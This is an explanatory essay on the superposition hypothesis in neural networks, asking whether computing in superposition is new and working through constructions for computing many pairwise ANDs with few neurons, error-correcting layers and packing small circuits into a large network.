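# Computation in Superposition: Is It the New Part of the Superposition Hypothesis?

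## What does the superposition hypothesis say, and what does computation add to it?

According to the superposition hypothesis, an artificial neural network can represent many more properties of its input than it has internal dimensions, because the properties have overlapping codes and only a few of them are present at any one time. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it runs. It was first used there to explain why people inspecting single neurons so often can't make sense of them. A stronger version adds that networks also calculate with these properties while they stay compressed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) put forward both versions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They acknowledge that the first has a long ancestry, but it is much less clear whether the second does.

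### Neurons, features and interference

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Typically, a layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each entry, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry that passes through the nonlinearity is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias, so a network of this kind can compute nonlinear functions only through its neurons.

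The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Some parts of a network, such as a language model's word embeddings, have no nonlinearity acting on each dimension, so it makes sense to count their dimensions but not neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French", with a value that is zero when the property is absent. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. When feature i is active with value fᵢ, the layer's activations contain fᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ, the feature direction. With m features in all, the activations are

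h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

Only this last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear, so the property can be a very complicated function of the text.

To find out whether feature i is active, one can take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If the directions have length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ).

The first term is the value we want. The sum is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions. The sum would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions, so some overlap is unavoidable when m exceeds d. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that among m unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For 1,000 features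 in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 0.095, so for at least one pair of features, the presence of one shifts the reading of the other by at least that much.

Interference is tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of directions that fit into a space with all pairwise overlaps below some small threshold grows exponentially with the dimension, so there is room for many directions that are almost at right angles. Second, features are often sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input. Most texts, for example, are not in French, do not mention a dog and do not concern tax law. When features are sparse, only a few of the terms in the interference sum are nonzero.

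### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of storage in superposition has two features and one dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so it holds a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Probability |
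|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readout is exact in the first three rows and wrong in the last, where the features cancel and both seem absent. Since h is 0 whether both features are active or neither is, no readout could distinguish the two cases. The scheme is still useful because the two features are rarely active together.

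Shi and colleagues work out how well it does. Their measure is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout recovers: 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The squared error on f₁ is 1 with probability p² and 0 otherwise, and the variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The ReLU recovers about 0.89 of the variance of f₁ at p = 0.1 and about 0.99 at p = 0.01, and this fraction approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The best linear estimate of f₁, which is p + h/2, recovers exactly half at every p, because f₁ and f₂ each contribute half the variance of h. With p = 0.01, it returns 0.51 when f₁ alone is active and −0.49 when f₂ alone is active. The ReLU removes this negative interference, but a linear map can't. A linear probe (a linear readout fitted to a trained network to test for a feature) can therefore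 score badly on a feature that the network holds in usable form.

The alternative is to use the one dimension for f₁ alone and leave out f₂. If one always guesses 0 for f₂, the total expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared code. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such codes in training. They trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output. With 5 dimensions and 20 features of unequal importance, all of them always active, the network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the pair above and then in other geometric arrangements. A version without the output ReLU never represented more than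 five. So for storage, at least in toy networks, there is a worked-out theory and a demonstration that gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error) produces the codes the theory describes.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

The hypothesis began with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the scale with an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

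A rotation can make dimensions polysemantic without putting features in superposition. Suppose two features are stored in two dimensions, one holding (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Each dimension depends on both features, so each looks polysemantic when examined alone. But the two feature directions are still at right angles. Adding the two numbers and dividing by √2 gives back f₁ exactly, whether or not f₂ is active, so no sparsity is needed. The features just don't line up with the axes. Discarding the first number leaves, up to scale, the table's one-dimensional code, where the features can cancel each other and recovering them depends on sparsity.

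For this reason, Shi and colleagues use a definition that doesn't refer to neurons. Features are in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's in the set and a single readout recovers all the features to within a stated tolerance. The overlap requirement excludes the rotated code, and the recovery requirement excludes sets of directions from which the features' values can't be recovered.

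The essay on polysemanticity gives a less obvious example, a network with four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution computes the squares of x + y and x − y, whose difference is 4xy. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both and may suspect superposition, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has more neurons than that. But one could equally call x + y and x − y the real features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made a similar point in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must stand for two things.

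### From storage to computation

In the storage experiments, the network has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Elhage and colleagues ran into a difficulty when they put a ReLU on the narrow layer too, to make it more like a layer of real neurons. When the biases were trainable, the network learned to make them all positive, which moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Storage needs the narrow layer's dimensions but not its nonlinearity, which training effectively removed.

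Networks also compute with the features they store. Suppose a layer holds 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, among them "the text is in French" and "the text is a recipe", and a later layer has to compute whether the text is a French recipe. If features are 0 or 1, one neuron can do this with ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If the network needs the same for every pair of features, and each pair has its own neuron, it needs 499,500 neurons. Storing the features in superposition doesn't reduce that number. A network that could use superposition only for storage would compress its features between computing steps and decompress them before each computation. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this use representational superposition and distinguish it from the case where superposition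 itself makes the computation more efficient.

Elhage and colleagues went further and said they believed networks could compute "entirely in superposition rather than just using it as storage". They pictured trained networks as noisy simulations of much larger ones. In the larger network, each feature has its own neuron, most neurons are inactive on any given input, and there is no interference. The smaller network approximates the same computation with shared neurons, which adds noise. Their direct evidence was slight. It came from one toy task, in which a network computed the absolute values of its inputs, and they said they had shown computation in superposition only in certain limited cases.

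From here on, computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse features than a layer has neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions. Being able to store features in superposition does not guarantee being able to compute with them. For example, the logical AND of the two features stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂ cannot be recovered from h. The AND equals 1 only when both features are active, and h then looks the same as when neither is. As p shrinks, recovery of each feature approaches perfection, but the AND remains unrecoverable because the code saves space by giving up the one input on which the AND is 1. A code that supports computation has to keep such combinations distinct, which takes more space. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, proves that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features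 takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, whereas a layer can store m′ Boolean features in on the order of log m′ dimensions.

### The case for fewer variables

Computation also matters because storage alone may not be very significant. A sceptic can accept every result about storage and still see no need to talk about the m features. Each of a layer's d dimensions holds a number with some precision, and d such numbers together can take an enormous number of distinct values, so it is not very surprising that they can encode a long list with only a few nonzero entries. Everything downstream is still a function of those d values, so the sceptic can treat them, rather than the features, as the network's variables.

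In the one-dimensional example, the sceptic would say that the network has one variable, h, which is positive for one kind of input and negative for another. If a later layer only looks the features up again, they are entries in a table indexed by h. The dense description, with at most d variables in an ordinary basis, is then shorter and loses nothing. Bushnaq's entropy example supports the same view, since some of what looks like many features sharing a direction may be a single quantity that nobody has recognised yet.

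Evidence of computation might answer the sceptic, where more evidence of storage will not. Suppose that 100 neurons compute thousands of separate ANDs over 1,000 sparse features. The layer could still be described in the sceptic's 100 dense variables, because it has 100 neurons, but that description would no longer explain anything. Each variable would mix a great many features, so saying what the layer does in terms of them would more or less mean writing out the weight matrix. In terms of the sparse features, one sentence is enough: for each pair, the layer computes whether both are present.

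This argument is about which description is shorter, so it comes in degrees, and the sceptic's view would still be fairly easy to defend if a network computed only a few extra functions. The question still matters considerably for interpretability, because the answer determines whether a list of all a model's features would have d entries or vastly more. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers would one day make such a list to establish that a model has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception.

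### What would count as a precursor

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea", and they named related work in earlier interpretability research, compressed sensing in mathematics, and the distributed and population codes of neuroscience and deep learning. This work seems to be about storing and recovering information, which suggests that computation is the new part of the hypothesis. That could easily be wrong, because the lack of a cited precursor for computation is only weak evidence that none existed.

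Testing whether the idea is new requires a fixed standard. On a loose reading, "computing with overlapping codes" describes almost any neural network whose units take part in more than one pattern, which would make the idea decades old. A strict enough reading excludes even the 2022 experiment. The five conditions below are an attempt at a standard that applies equally to old and new theories. In them, m is the number of input features, d the number of neurons, s the number of features active at once, and m′ the number of functions computed.

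1. More functions than neurons: m′ is greater than d. With a neuron for every function there is nothing to share. Only nonlinear functions count towards m′, since a layer supports any number of linear readouts at no cost in neurons. One also has to check that the network really computes the functions it seems to compute. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and traces the apparent gain to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

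2. Several features active at once: s is at least 2. If only one feature is ever active, interference never adds up, and the network can treat its input as one item from a list and look up the answer. The code h = f₁ − f₂ is flawless under that restriction and useless for AND without it.

3. Inputs and outputs both compressed. In the absolute-value experiment only the middle layer was narrow, while the inputs and outputs each had a full dimension per feature. A layer deep inside a real network has no such luxury if the hypothesis is true. It receives features that already overlap and has to pass its results on in the same condition.

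4. Layers chainable with bounded error. Simulating a larger network means simulating all its layers, and the noise in one layer's output becomes noise in the next layer's input. If every layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would exceed 10 after ten layers. Something has to bring the error back down along the way.

5. Found by training. Weights chosen by hand can prove that a thing is possible, but the hypothesis is about networks that nobody designed. Training often settles for solutions that are good without being the best, as the essay on polysemanticity points out, and these may lack the structure that an ideal solution would have.

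Some of the conditions matter more than others in deciding who had the idea first. Someone who, long before 2022, wired a network by hand to compute many functions of overlapping codes with shared neurons would have had the idea, even if no training procedure of the time could have found those weights. Failing the fifth condition is therefore only a weak objection to a proposed precursor, though it is a strong objection to the claim that today's networks work this way. A scheme that fails the first condition, because it uses at least one neuron for every nonlinear function it computes, does not compute in superposition, even if it stores its data that way.

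## How can one layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

A layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, even though each neuron applies its nonlinearity only once. The best-studied example is a task that Hänni and colleagues call universal AND, or U-AND. The input is a list of m features with values 0 or 1, of which at most s are active at once, and the task is to compute the logical AND of every pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of functions grows with the square of m. Hänni and colleagues construct a single layer of ReLU neurons that makes all these ANDs available, up to a small error, with far fewer neurons than pairs.

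### Sharing neurons among pairs

The obvious circuit uses a separate neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of features, as in the French-recipe example. It is exact on every input, but on sparse inputs nearly all the neurons output zero. If three of 1,000 features are active, they form three pairs, and the neurons for the other 499,497 pairs output zero.

The shared circuit uses the idle neurons by making each one respond to many pairs of features. The weight from each feature to each neuron is set at random to 1 with probability p, and to 0 otherwise. The weights are drawn once and then stay fixed. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its value is max(0, n − 1), where n is the number of active features connected to it with weight 1. This value is positive only when at least two of those features are active.

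A positive value on one neuron is weak evidence for any particular pair, because any two of the features it reads could have caused it. Combining many neurons gives stronger evidence. Call the set of neurons that read a feature its codeword. The codewords of features k and l share about dp² neurons. When k and l are both active, all of these shared neurons are positive. When some other pair is active, only the shared neurons that also read that pair are positive, and there are few of these when p is small. So the readout for "k and l" is the average value of the shared neurons.

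For a shared neuron, the value is

max(0, xₖ + xₗ − 1 + Z),

where Z is the number of other active features that it reads. When Z is 0, this is the naive neuron's formula and the value is exactly right. All the error comes from Z.

### A worked example

In an example with m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons, p = 0.1 and s = 3, each neuron reads about 100 features, each feature's codeword contains about 1,000 neurons, and any two codewords share about 100. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron, and each neuron is used to read out about 5,000 pairs. An active feature outside the pair affects a given shared neuron with probability 0.1, which gives the following averages when exactly three features are active.

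| Active features | Value of a shared neuron | Average readout | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members and one other | 1 + Z | 1.1 | 1 |
| One member and two others | Z | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three others | max(0, Z − 1) | 0.03 | 0 |

In the last row, a shared neuron stays at zero unless it reads at least two of the three active features. It reads exactly two with probability 0.027, which gives a value of 1, and all three with probability 0.001, which gives a value of 2, so its average value is 0.029. The middle row is more of a problem because the active member already cancels the bias of −1, so one more active feature is enough to push the neuron above zero.

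Sparsity keeps Z small, because at most three features are active at once and each has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a given neuron. Averaging reduces the variation that remains. In the middle row, the error on a single shared neuron is usually 0, sometimes 1 and occasionally 2, but the average over 100 neurons stays close to 0.2. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, approximates the variance of such an average as βsp(1 − p)/(dp²), where β is a constant that allows for the ReLU and dp² is the number of shared neurons. In the middle row two outside features are active and the ReLU changes nothing, so the variance is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0018 and the readouts typically lie within about 0.04 of 0.2.

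More neurons reduce both parts of the error. Lowering p to 0.05 would halve the 0.2, but with 10,000 neurons it would also leave only 25 shared neurons per pair to average over. Keeping 100 shared neurons per pair would take 40,000 neurons in total. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many neurons, which is why the theorems include a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

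The figures in the table are averages over the random wiring, and some combinations do much worse. For a pair with exactly 100 shared neurons, the readout in the middle row reaches 0.5 in about one in a billion cases. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose a pair, its active member and the two outside features, so hundreds of them will give readouts of 0.5 or more when the correct answer is 0. A threshold at 0.9 would almost certainly still sort every case correctly, because the readout is never below 1 when the AND is true. But more neurons are needed to keep every readout close to its correct value on every input.

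Hänni and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by adding up the chances of failure. With s fixed, there are fewer than mˢ inputs with exactly s active features. For each input, the chance that a random wiring produces too large an error falls faster than any power of m. The sum of these chances therefore goes to zero as m grows, so for large m some wiring works for every input. They set p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons, and conclude that a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough.

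For large m, a power of log m is much smaller than m, let alone the number of pairs. This does not contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound of about √(m′ log m′) neurons for computing m′ functions. Their bound applies to a network design that can be configured to compute any chosen list of ANDs in any order, while U-AND is one fixed list.

The same construction works for more than two features. With a bias of −2, a neuron is positive only when at least three of the features it reads are active, so the neurons that three codewords share can be used to read out a three-way AND. If p is raised to about 0.215, each triple still shares about 100 of the 10,000 neurons, and 1,000 features form about 166 million triples. Any Boolean function of a few inputs can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes. For example, the exclusive or of two features is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Hänni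 and colleagues use this to put small Boolean circuits into a single layer, though the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

### How accurate a readout has to be

Whether a layer has computed a function depends on what counts as having the result. Hänni and colleagues use a definition that they call ε-linear representation. A set of features is ε-linearly represented in a layer's activations a(x) if each feature fₖ has a vector rₖ and a constant cₖ such that

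|rₖ · a(x) + cₖ − fₖ(x)| < ε for every input x.

The readout has to be linear, and it has to be accurate on every permitted input, however rare.

Meeting the definition shows that a layer has added something only if ε is below 1/4, because a linear function plus a constant can approximate the AND to within 1/4 without any neurons. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when none, one or both of the features are active, so it is never off by more than 1/4. No other formula of this kind does better. If r is any linear function plus a constant, then r(1,1) + r(0,0) = r(1,0) + r(0,1). For a perfect AND the left side would be 1 and the right side 0, so the four errors must together account for a difference of 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more.

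An error of 1/4 is also too large for later layers to compute with reliably. Suppose a later layer needs the number of complete pairs among (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). Adding the two crude formulas gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the features are paired. It equals 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are active (one complete pair) and when only x₁ and x₃ are active (no complete pairs).

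By this standard, the worked example gives a mixed result. Subtracting 0.1 from every readout changes the averages to 1.0, 0.1 and −0.07, all well within 1/4 of the correct answers, but the worst cases are still off by at least 0.4. The 10,000 neurons are much more accurate than the crude formula on typical inputs, though with this readout they are less accurate on the worst ones.

Interpretability researchers often use a weaker definition, which requires only that a feature be linearly separable. This means that along some direction in activation space, every input with the feature has a higher value than every input without it, but the gap may be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues show the problem with this definition using inputs (x, y), where x and y each range from −1 to 1. Let f₁ be 1 when x > 0 and f₂ be 1 when y > 0. Both features are linearly separable, f₁ along x and f₂ along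 y. Their AND is 1 at (0.001, 0.5) and 0 at (−0.001, 0.5), but these points are so close together that a ReLU layer with moderate weights gives them nearly the same activations. With larger weights, the same problem occurs at points that are closer still, so no layer, however wide, can bring the error on the AND below 1/2 for all inputs.

A ReLU layer can make this AND linearly separable, although Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that none can. The function |x + y| − |x − y| − 2 ReLU(−x) takes five ReLU neurons and is positive exactly when x and y are both positive. Their argument relies on the limited steepness of a ReLU layer, and it proves that no such layer can separate the cases with a margin. The margin matters here because a later layer with any noise of its own can make little use of a difference that shrinks to zero near the boundary.

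Features that are ε-linearly represented with a small ε can be combined. If two readouts, r₁ and r₂, are each within ε of their features, then ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) is within 2ε of the features' AND. The error may double at each step, so separate error-correction layers are needed to stop it from growing over many layers.

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues meet a different standard, in which a readout followed by a ReLU must have a small average error. The one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂ meets that standard when the features are rare enough. It fails the ε-linear standard for every ε up to 1/2, no matter how rare the features are, because h is 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is.

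### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far the layer has received each feature on a separate input line. Inside a network that uses superposition, it would receive a d-dimensional vector h in which all m features overlap, with m larger than d. The dot product of h with the feature direction wₖ gives xₖ plus interference. This step and the neuron's weighted sum are both linear, so a single set of weights can do both. Each neuron's weight vector becomes the sum of the directions of the features it is meant to read.

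The difficulty is that every feature in the neuron's subset now contributes some interference, including those that are inactive. The size of the total follows from a rough calculation. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so for a fixed number of active features the estimate for each inactive feature is off by about that much. A neuron reads about pm features. Since p can't be much smaller than 1/√d without leaving some pairs with no shared neurons, pm is at least about m/√d. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and a sum of n of them grows only as √n. Leaving out logarithms, the total noise in a neuron is then about

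√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5).

The signal has size 1, so the noise stays small only if m is well below d^1.5, or equivalently, if d is well above m^(2/3). With a million features, the noise is as large as the signal at a width of 10,000 and falls to about 0.18 at a width of 100,000.

The abstract gives m^(2/3) as the number of neurons U-AND needs when its inputs are in superposition. In the appendix, the same limit of about d^1.5 features is a condition for the error-correction layers. The theorem in the main text gives a smaller width, of order √m/ε² up to logarithms, but its proof is thin. The main text's only justification is that a careful accounting of the errors leads to √m. The appendix reaches the result by setting all but about √m of the features to zero and taking all the pairs among the rest, which is a smaller task than U-AND on all m features. So m^(2/3) is the safer figure for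 the sparse construction. That width still partly meets the third condition, because the layer takes in m compressed features and makes roughly m²/2 ANDs readable from fewer than m neurons.

### Random layers

The weights can be random, as long as the readouts are designed. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution and all biases set to zero very probably ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND. The layer needs a width of about 1/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. Networks typically start training with weights of roughly this kind.

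The readout for the AND of k and l adds the activations of neurons whose weights for k and l have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When k is inactive, flipping the sign of a neuron's weight for k does not change its activation, but it flips the neuron's sign in the readout. Both signs are equally likely, so the contributions cancel on average, whatever the other features are doing. When k and l are both active, the contributions no longer cancel, because the two weights in a same-sign neuron reinforce each other and push its input further up or further down. The ReLU cuts off the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones, so these neurons have a higher average activation than the opposite-sign neurons.

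In a simplified version, every weight is +1 or −1 and exactly two features are active. If these are k and l, neurons whose weights for k and l have the same sign receive an input of +2 or −2, so they output 2 or 0 and average 1. Neurons whose weights for k and l have opposite signs all output 0, so the difference between the two averages is 1. If only one of k and l is active, together with some third feature, both groups average 1/2 and the difference is 0.

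The signal weakens as more features become active. With k, l and one other feature active, the two averages are 1 and 1/2, so the difference drops to 1/2. A readout calibrated for two active features would give 1/2 even though both k and l are active. For compressed inputs, Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that all input vectors have about the same length, which holds when the same number of features is always active. Otherwise they need two more layers to even out the lengths.

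With that assumption, random layers can handle more features for their width than the sparse construction can. The number of compressed features can be any fixed power of d, and the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√d. For example, if d is large enough, a random layer of width d = m^(1/3) makes all the pairwise ANDs of m = d³ features readable. The doubtful proof of the √m figure therefore makes little difference to what is possible in principle.

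The same pattern of signs appears in a circuit that Newgas found by training small networks on U-AND. The circuit is dense, meaning that every neuron receives every input, but its weights take only two values, for example 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has weight 0.1 on both inputs, and class C has −0.25 on both. Class B₁ has 0.1 on the first input and −0.25 on the second, and B₂ has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the values are as follows.

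| Class of neuron | Neither active | Only x₁ active | Only x₂ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the random layer, the readout adds the neurons that treat the two inputs alike and subtracts those that treat them differently. Weighting the same four classes differently gives any other Boolean function of the two inputs. Other active features add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each class reduces it. Newgas estimates that the readout's variance is of order s²/d. For the sparse construction, his formula with p = log²m/√d gives a variance that shrinks only as 1/√d. So when few features are active and the layer is wide, the dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse one.

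Researchers studied random layers of this kind before anyone described superposition. Hänni and colleagues compare their theorem to 2008 results by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, which show that a layer of random nonlinear units with a fitted linear readout can approximate a wide range of functions. Hänni and colleagues point out that these earlier results, unlike theirs, assume fewer true features than dimensions. Neuroscientists have studied similar random mixing in populations of brain cells. The theorem is also a warning for interpretability, because it means that a probe can find a function that the network doesn't use.

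### Limits of the result

The bounds are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as m grows without limit and don't specify the constant factors. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of log₂ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million. Dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 × 10¹², or five times as many neurons as there are pairs. With natural logarithms, the result is about a quarter of the number of pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a layer with a million features would save any neurons. It doesn't explain the worked example either, because the formula for p gives about 0.99 there with base-2 logarithms, so practically every neuron would read every feature. The bound is probably loose, since the example gets useful average readouts with one neuron for every 50 pairs.

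The assumption of fixed sparsity matters more. The theorems hold s constant while m grows, and the example quickly gets worse as s increases. With ten active features instead of three, a pair with one active member has an average readout of 0.9, because each of the nine active features outside the pair may connect to a neuron the pair shares. A pair whose two members are the only active features has a readout of 1, so this true AND is nearly impossible to tell apart from the false one. Lowering p would restore the gap but require more neurons, as described above.

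The features also have to be Boolean. If two features are both at half strength, the naive neuron outputs ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, the same as if both were absent. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that many features in real networks are continuous and that some are not sparse, and they leave both cases to later work.

Finally, the solution depends heavily on the readouts, even though they use no neurons. There is one for each of the 499,500 pairs, and whoever builds them has to know the wiring. As Shi and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to a limited number of examples would find these readouts, or that training would find the weights.

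A sceptic about features can therefore redescribe the layer. In the example, each neuron counts the active features in a set of about 100 and subtracts one. Described this way, the layer computes 10,000 functions with 10,000 neurons, and no neuron is shared between functions. This would be the better description if the sets were natural groups, such as 100 breeds of dog. With random sets it explains very little, and if the next layer picks out particular pairs, one needs to know about the ANDs. But U-AND has only readouts in place of a next layer, so which description is better depends on what a real network does with the result.

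## Can such layers be chained, and how many functions fit in a network of a given size?

The readouts of a U-AND layer can tolerate a small error because no later layer uses them. In a deep network, each layer computes with the previous layer's results, including their errors, so chaining such layers is only useful if the errors stay small. Even then, a network of a given width can compute far fewer functions than the number of features it can store.

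### Removing errors between layers

Each layer of ANDs can double the error. Digital electronics avoids this problem because each gate pushes its output voltage back towards one of two standard levels. A neural network could do this for every feature separately, but it would need at least one neuron per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition.

Hänni and colleagues therefore round the values of the neurons instead of the features. Their error-correction layer estimates every feature from the incoming activations with a linear readout, then re-encodes the estimates with a new random code in which each active feature adds +1 or −1 to about √(d/s) of the d neurons. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can perform them. Because the features are 0 or 1, perfect estimates would give every neuron a whole number. In practice each neuron receives a whole number plus some noise,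 and the layer rounds the sum.

The rounding function uses ReLUs too. The difference 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 when x is below 1/3, 1 when x is above 2/3, and rises linearly in between. Four shifted or reflected copies, using eight ReLUs in total, make a staircase from −2 to 2. It rounds 0.8 to 1 and −0.2 to 0. If no neuron is off by more than 1/3, rounding removes the old errors completely. The new code has its own interference of about √(s/d) per readout, and errors occasionally occur when three or more active features push the same neuron beyond the end of the staircase.

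The noise that reaches each neuron limits the number of features, m. For a fixed s, this noise is about √(m/d^1.5), the same as for U-AND on compressed inputs, so m again has to be well below d^1.5.

Hänni and colleagues' main claim about depth is that a network of width d, by alternating AND layers with correction layers, can emulate a Boolean circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, up to logarithmic factors. Each circuit layer takes two network layers, and the circuit's depth can be any fixed power of its width. At most s gates may output 1 in any layer, and a circuit with m gates per layer requires a network width of about m^(2/3)s². This sparsity condition excludes many ordinary circuits. For example, a layer that negates 1,000 features, three of which are active, has 997 active outputs.

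The claim also leaves out a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. For fixed s, this excludes no inputs once m is large, because there are only about mˢ inputs with s active features. The exclusion matters if s grows as a power of m, because the number of inputs then grows much faster.

Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, which is fair, since parts of the appendix are still notes. But the exponents are consistent. For fixed s, an AND layer leaves errors of about 1/√d, and a correction layer can handle errors up to about d^(1/4)/√m, so it can handle the AND layer's errors as long as m is below d^1.5.

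The constant factors are large. In the easiest case, only one of a million features is active. For practically every neuron to be within 1/3 of the right whole number, the typical noise has to be about a fifth of that, which by the formula above requires d to be about 370,000. Rounding each of these values takes eight ReLUs, so the layer has about three million neurons for a million features. On this rough estimate, the scheme starts to save neurons only at about 26 million features. A better design might save neurons with far fewer features, but the theorem as it stands is about very large networks.

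Hänni and colleagues also mention weak evidence that real networks correct errors. In a small version of GPT-2, slight changes to an activation vector have little effect on the output, as one would expect if later layers removed small deviations.

### Packing small networks into a large one

Rounding works only if the features are Boolean. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a layer cannot correct an input of 0.8, because the true value could be 0.8 or 1. In 2024, Bushnaq and U-AND co-author Jake Mendel proposed a construction that allows continuous values. Their essay *Circuits in Superposition*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replaces the ANDs with whole neural networks.

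The construction packs T small networks, or circuits, into one large network. The circuits can compute anything, but only s of them receive a nonzero input at any time. If each circuit has b neurons per layer and the large network has d, the interesting case is Tb > d, where the large network has too few neurons to give each circuit its own.

As in U-AND, the circuits share neurons and the network takes averages. Each neuron of a small circuit has copies in several neurons of the large network, and each of those neurons serves many circuits. If two active circuits share a neuron, it receives conflicting inputs and gives a wrong value. But most copies of each circuit neuron are unaffected, so their average is close to the correct value. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the large network needs roughly s times as many parameters as all the circuits together, up to logarithmic factors. The number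 of circuits that fit would then grow with the number of weights, which is about d² per layer, rather than with the number of neurons.

This extends computation in superposition beyond sparse features. Only the circuits have to be sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Inside an active circuit, the variables can be dense and need not correspond to single directions.

The error calculation was correct for a single layer but not for several. A commenter on the essay reported that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, confirmed the mistake and published a modified construction.

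The excess noise comes from the inactive circuits. Their activations should be zero, but their weights are still part of the large network. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons. The inactive circuits' weights process the leaked signals, and the results leak back into the active circuits one layer later. Without countermeasures, the noise grows by a factor of about √(Tb/d) per layer, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits don't fit side by side.

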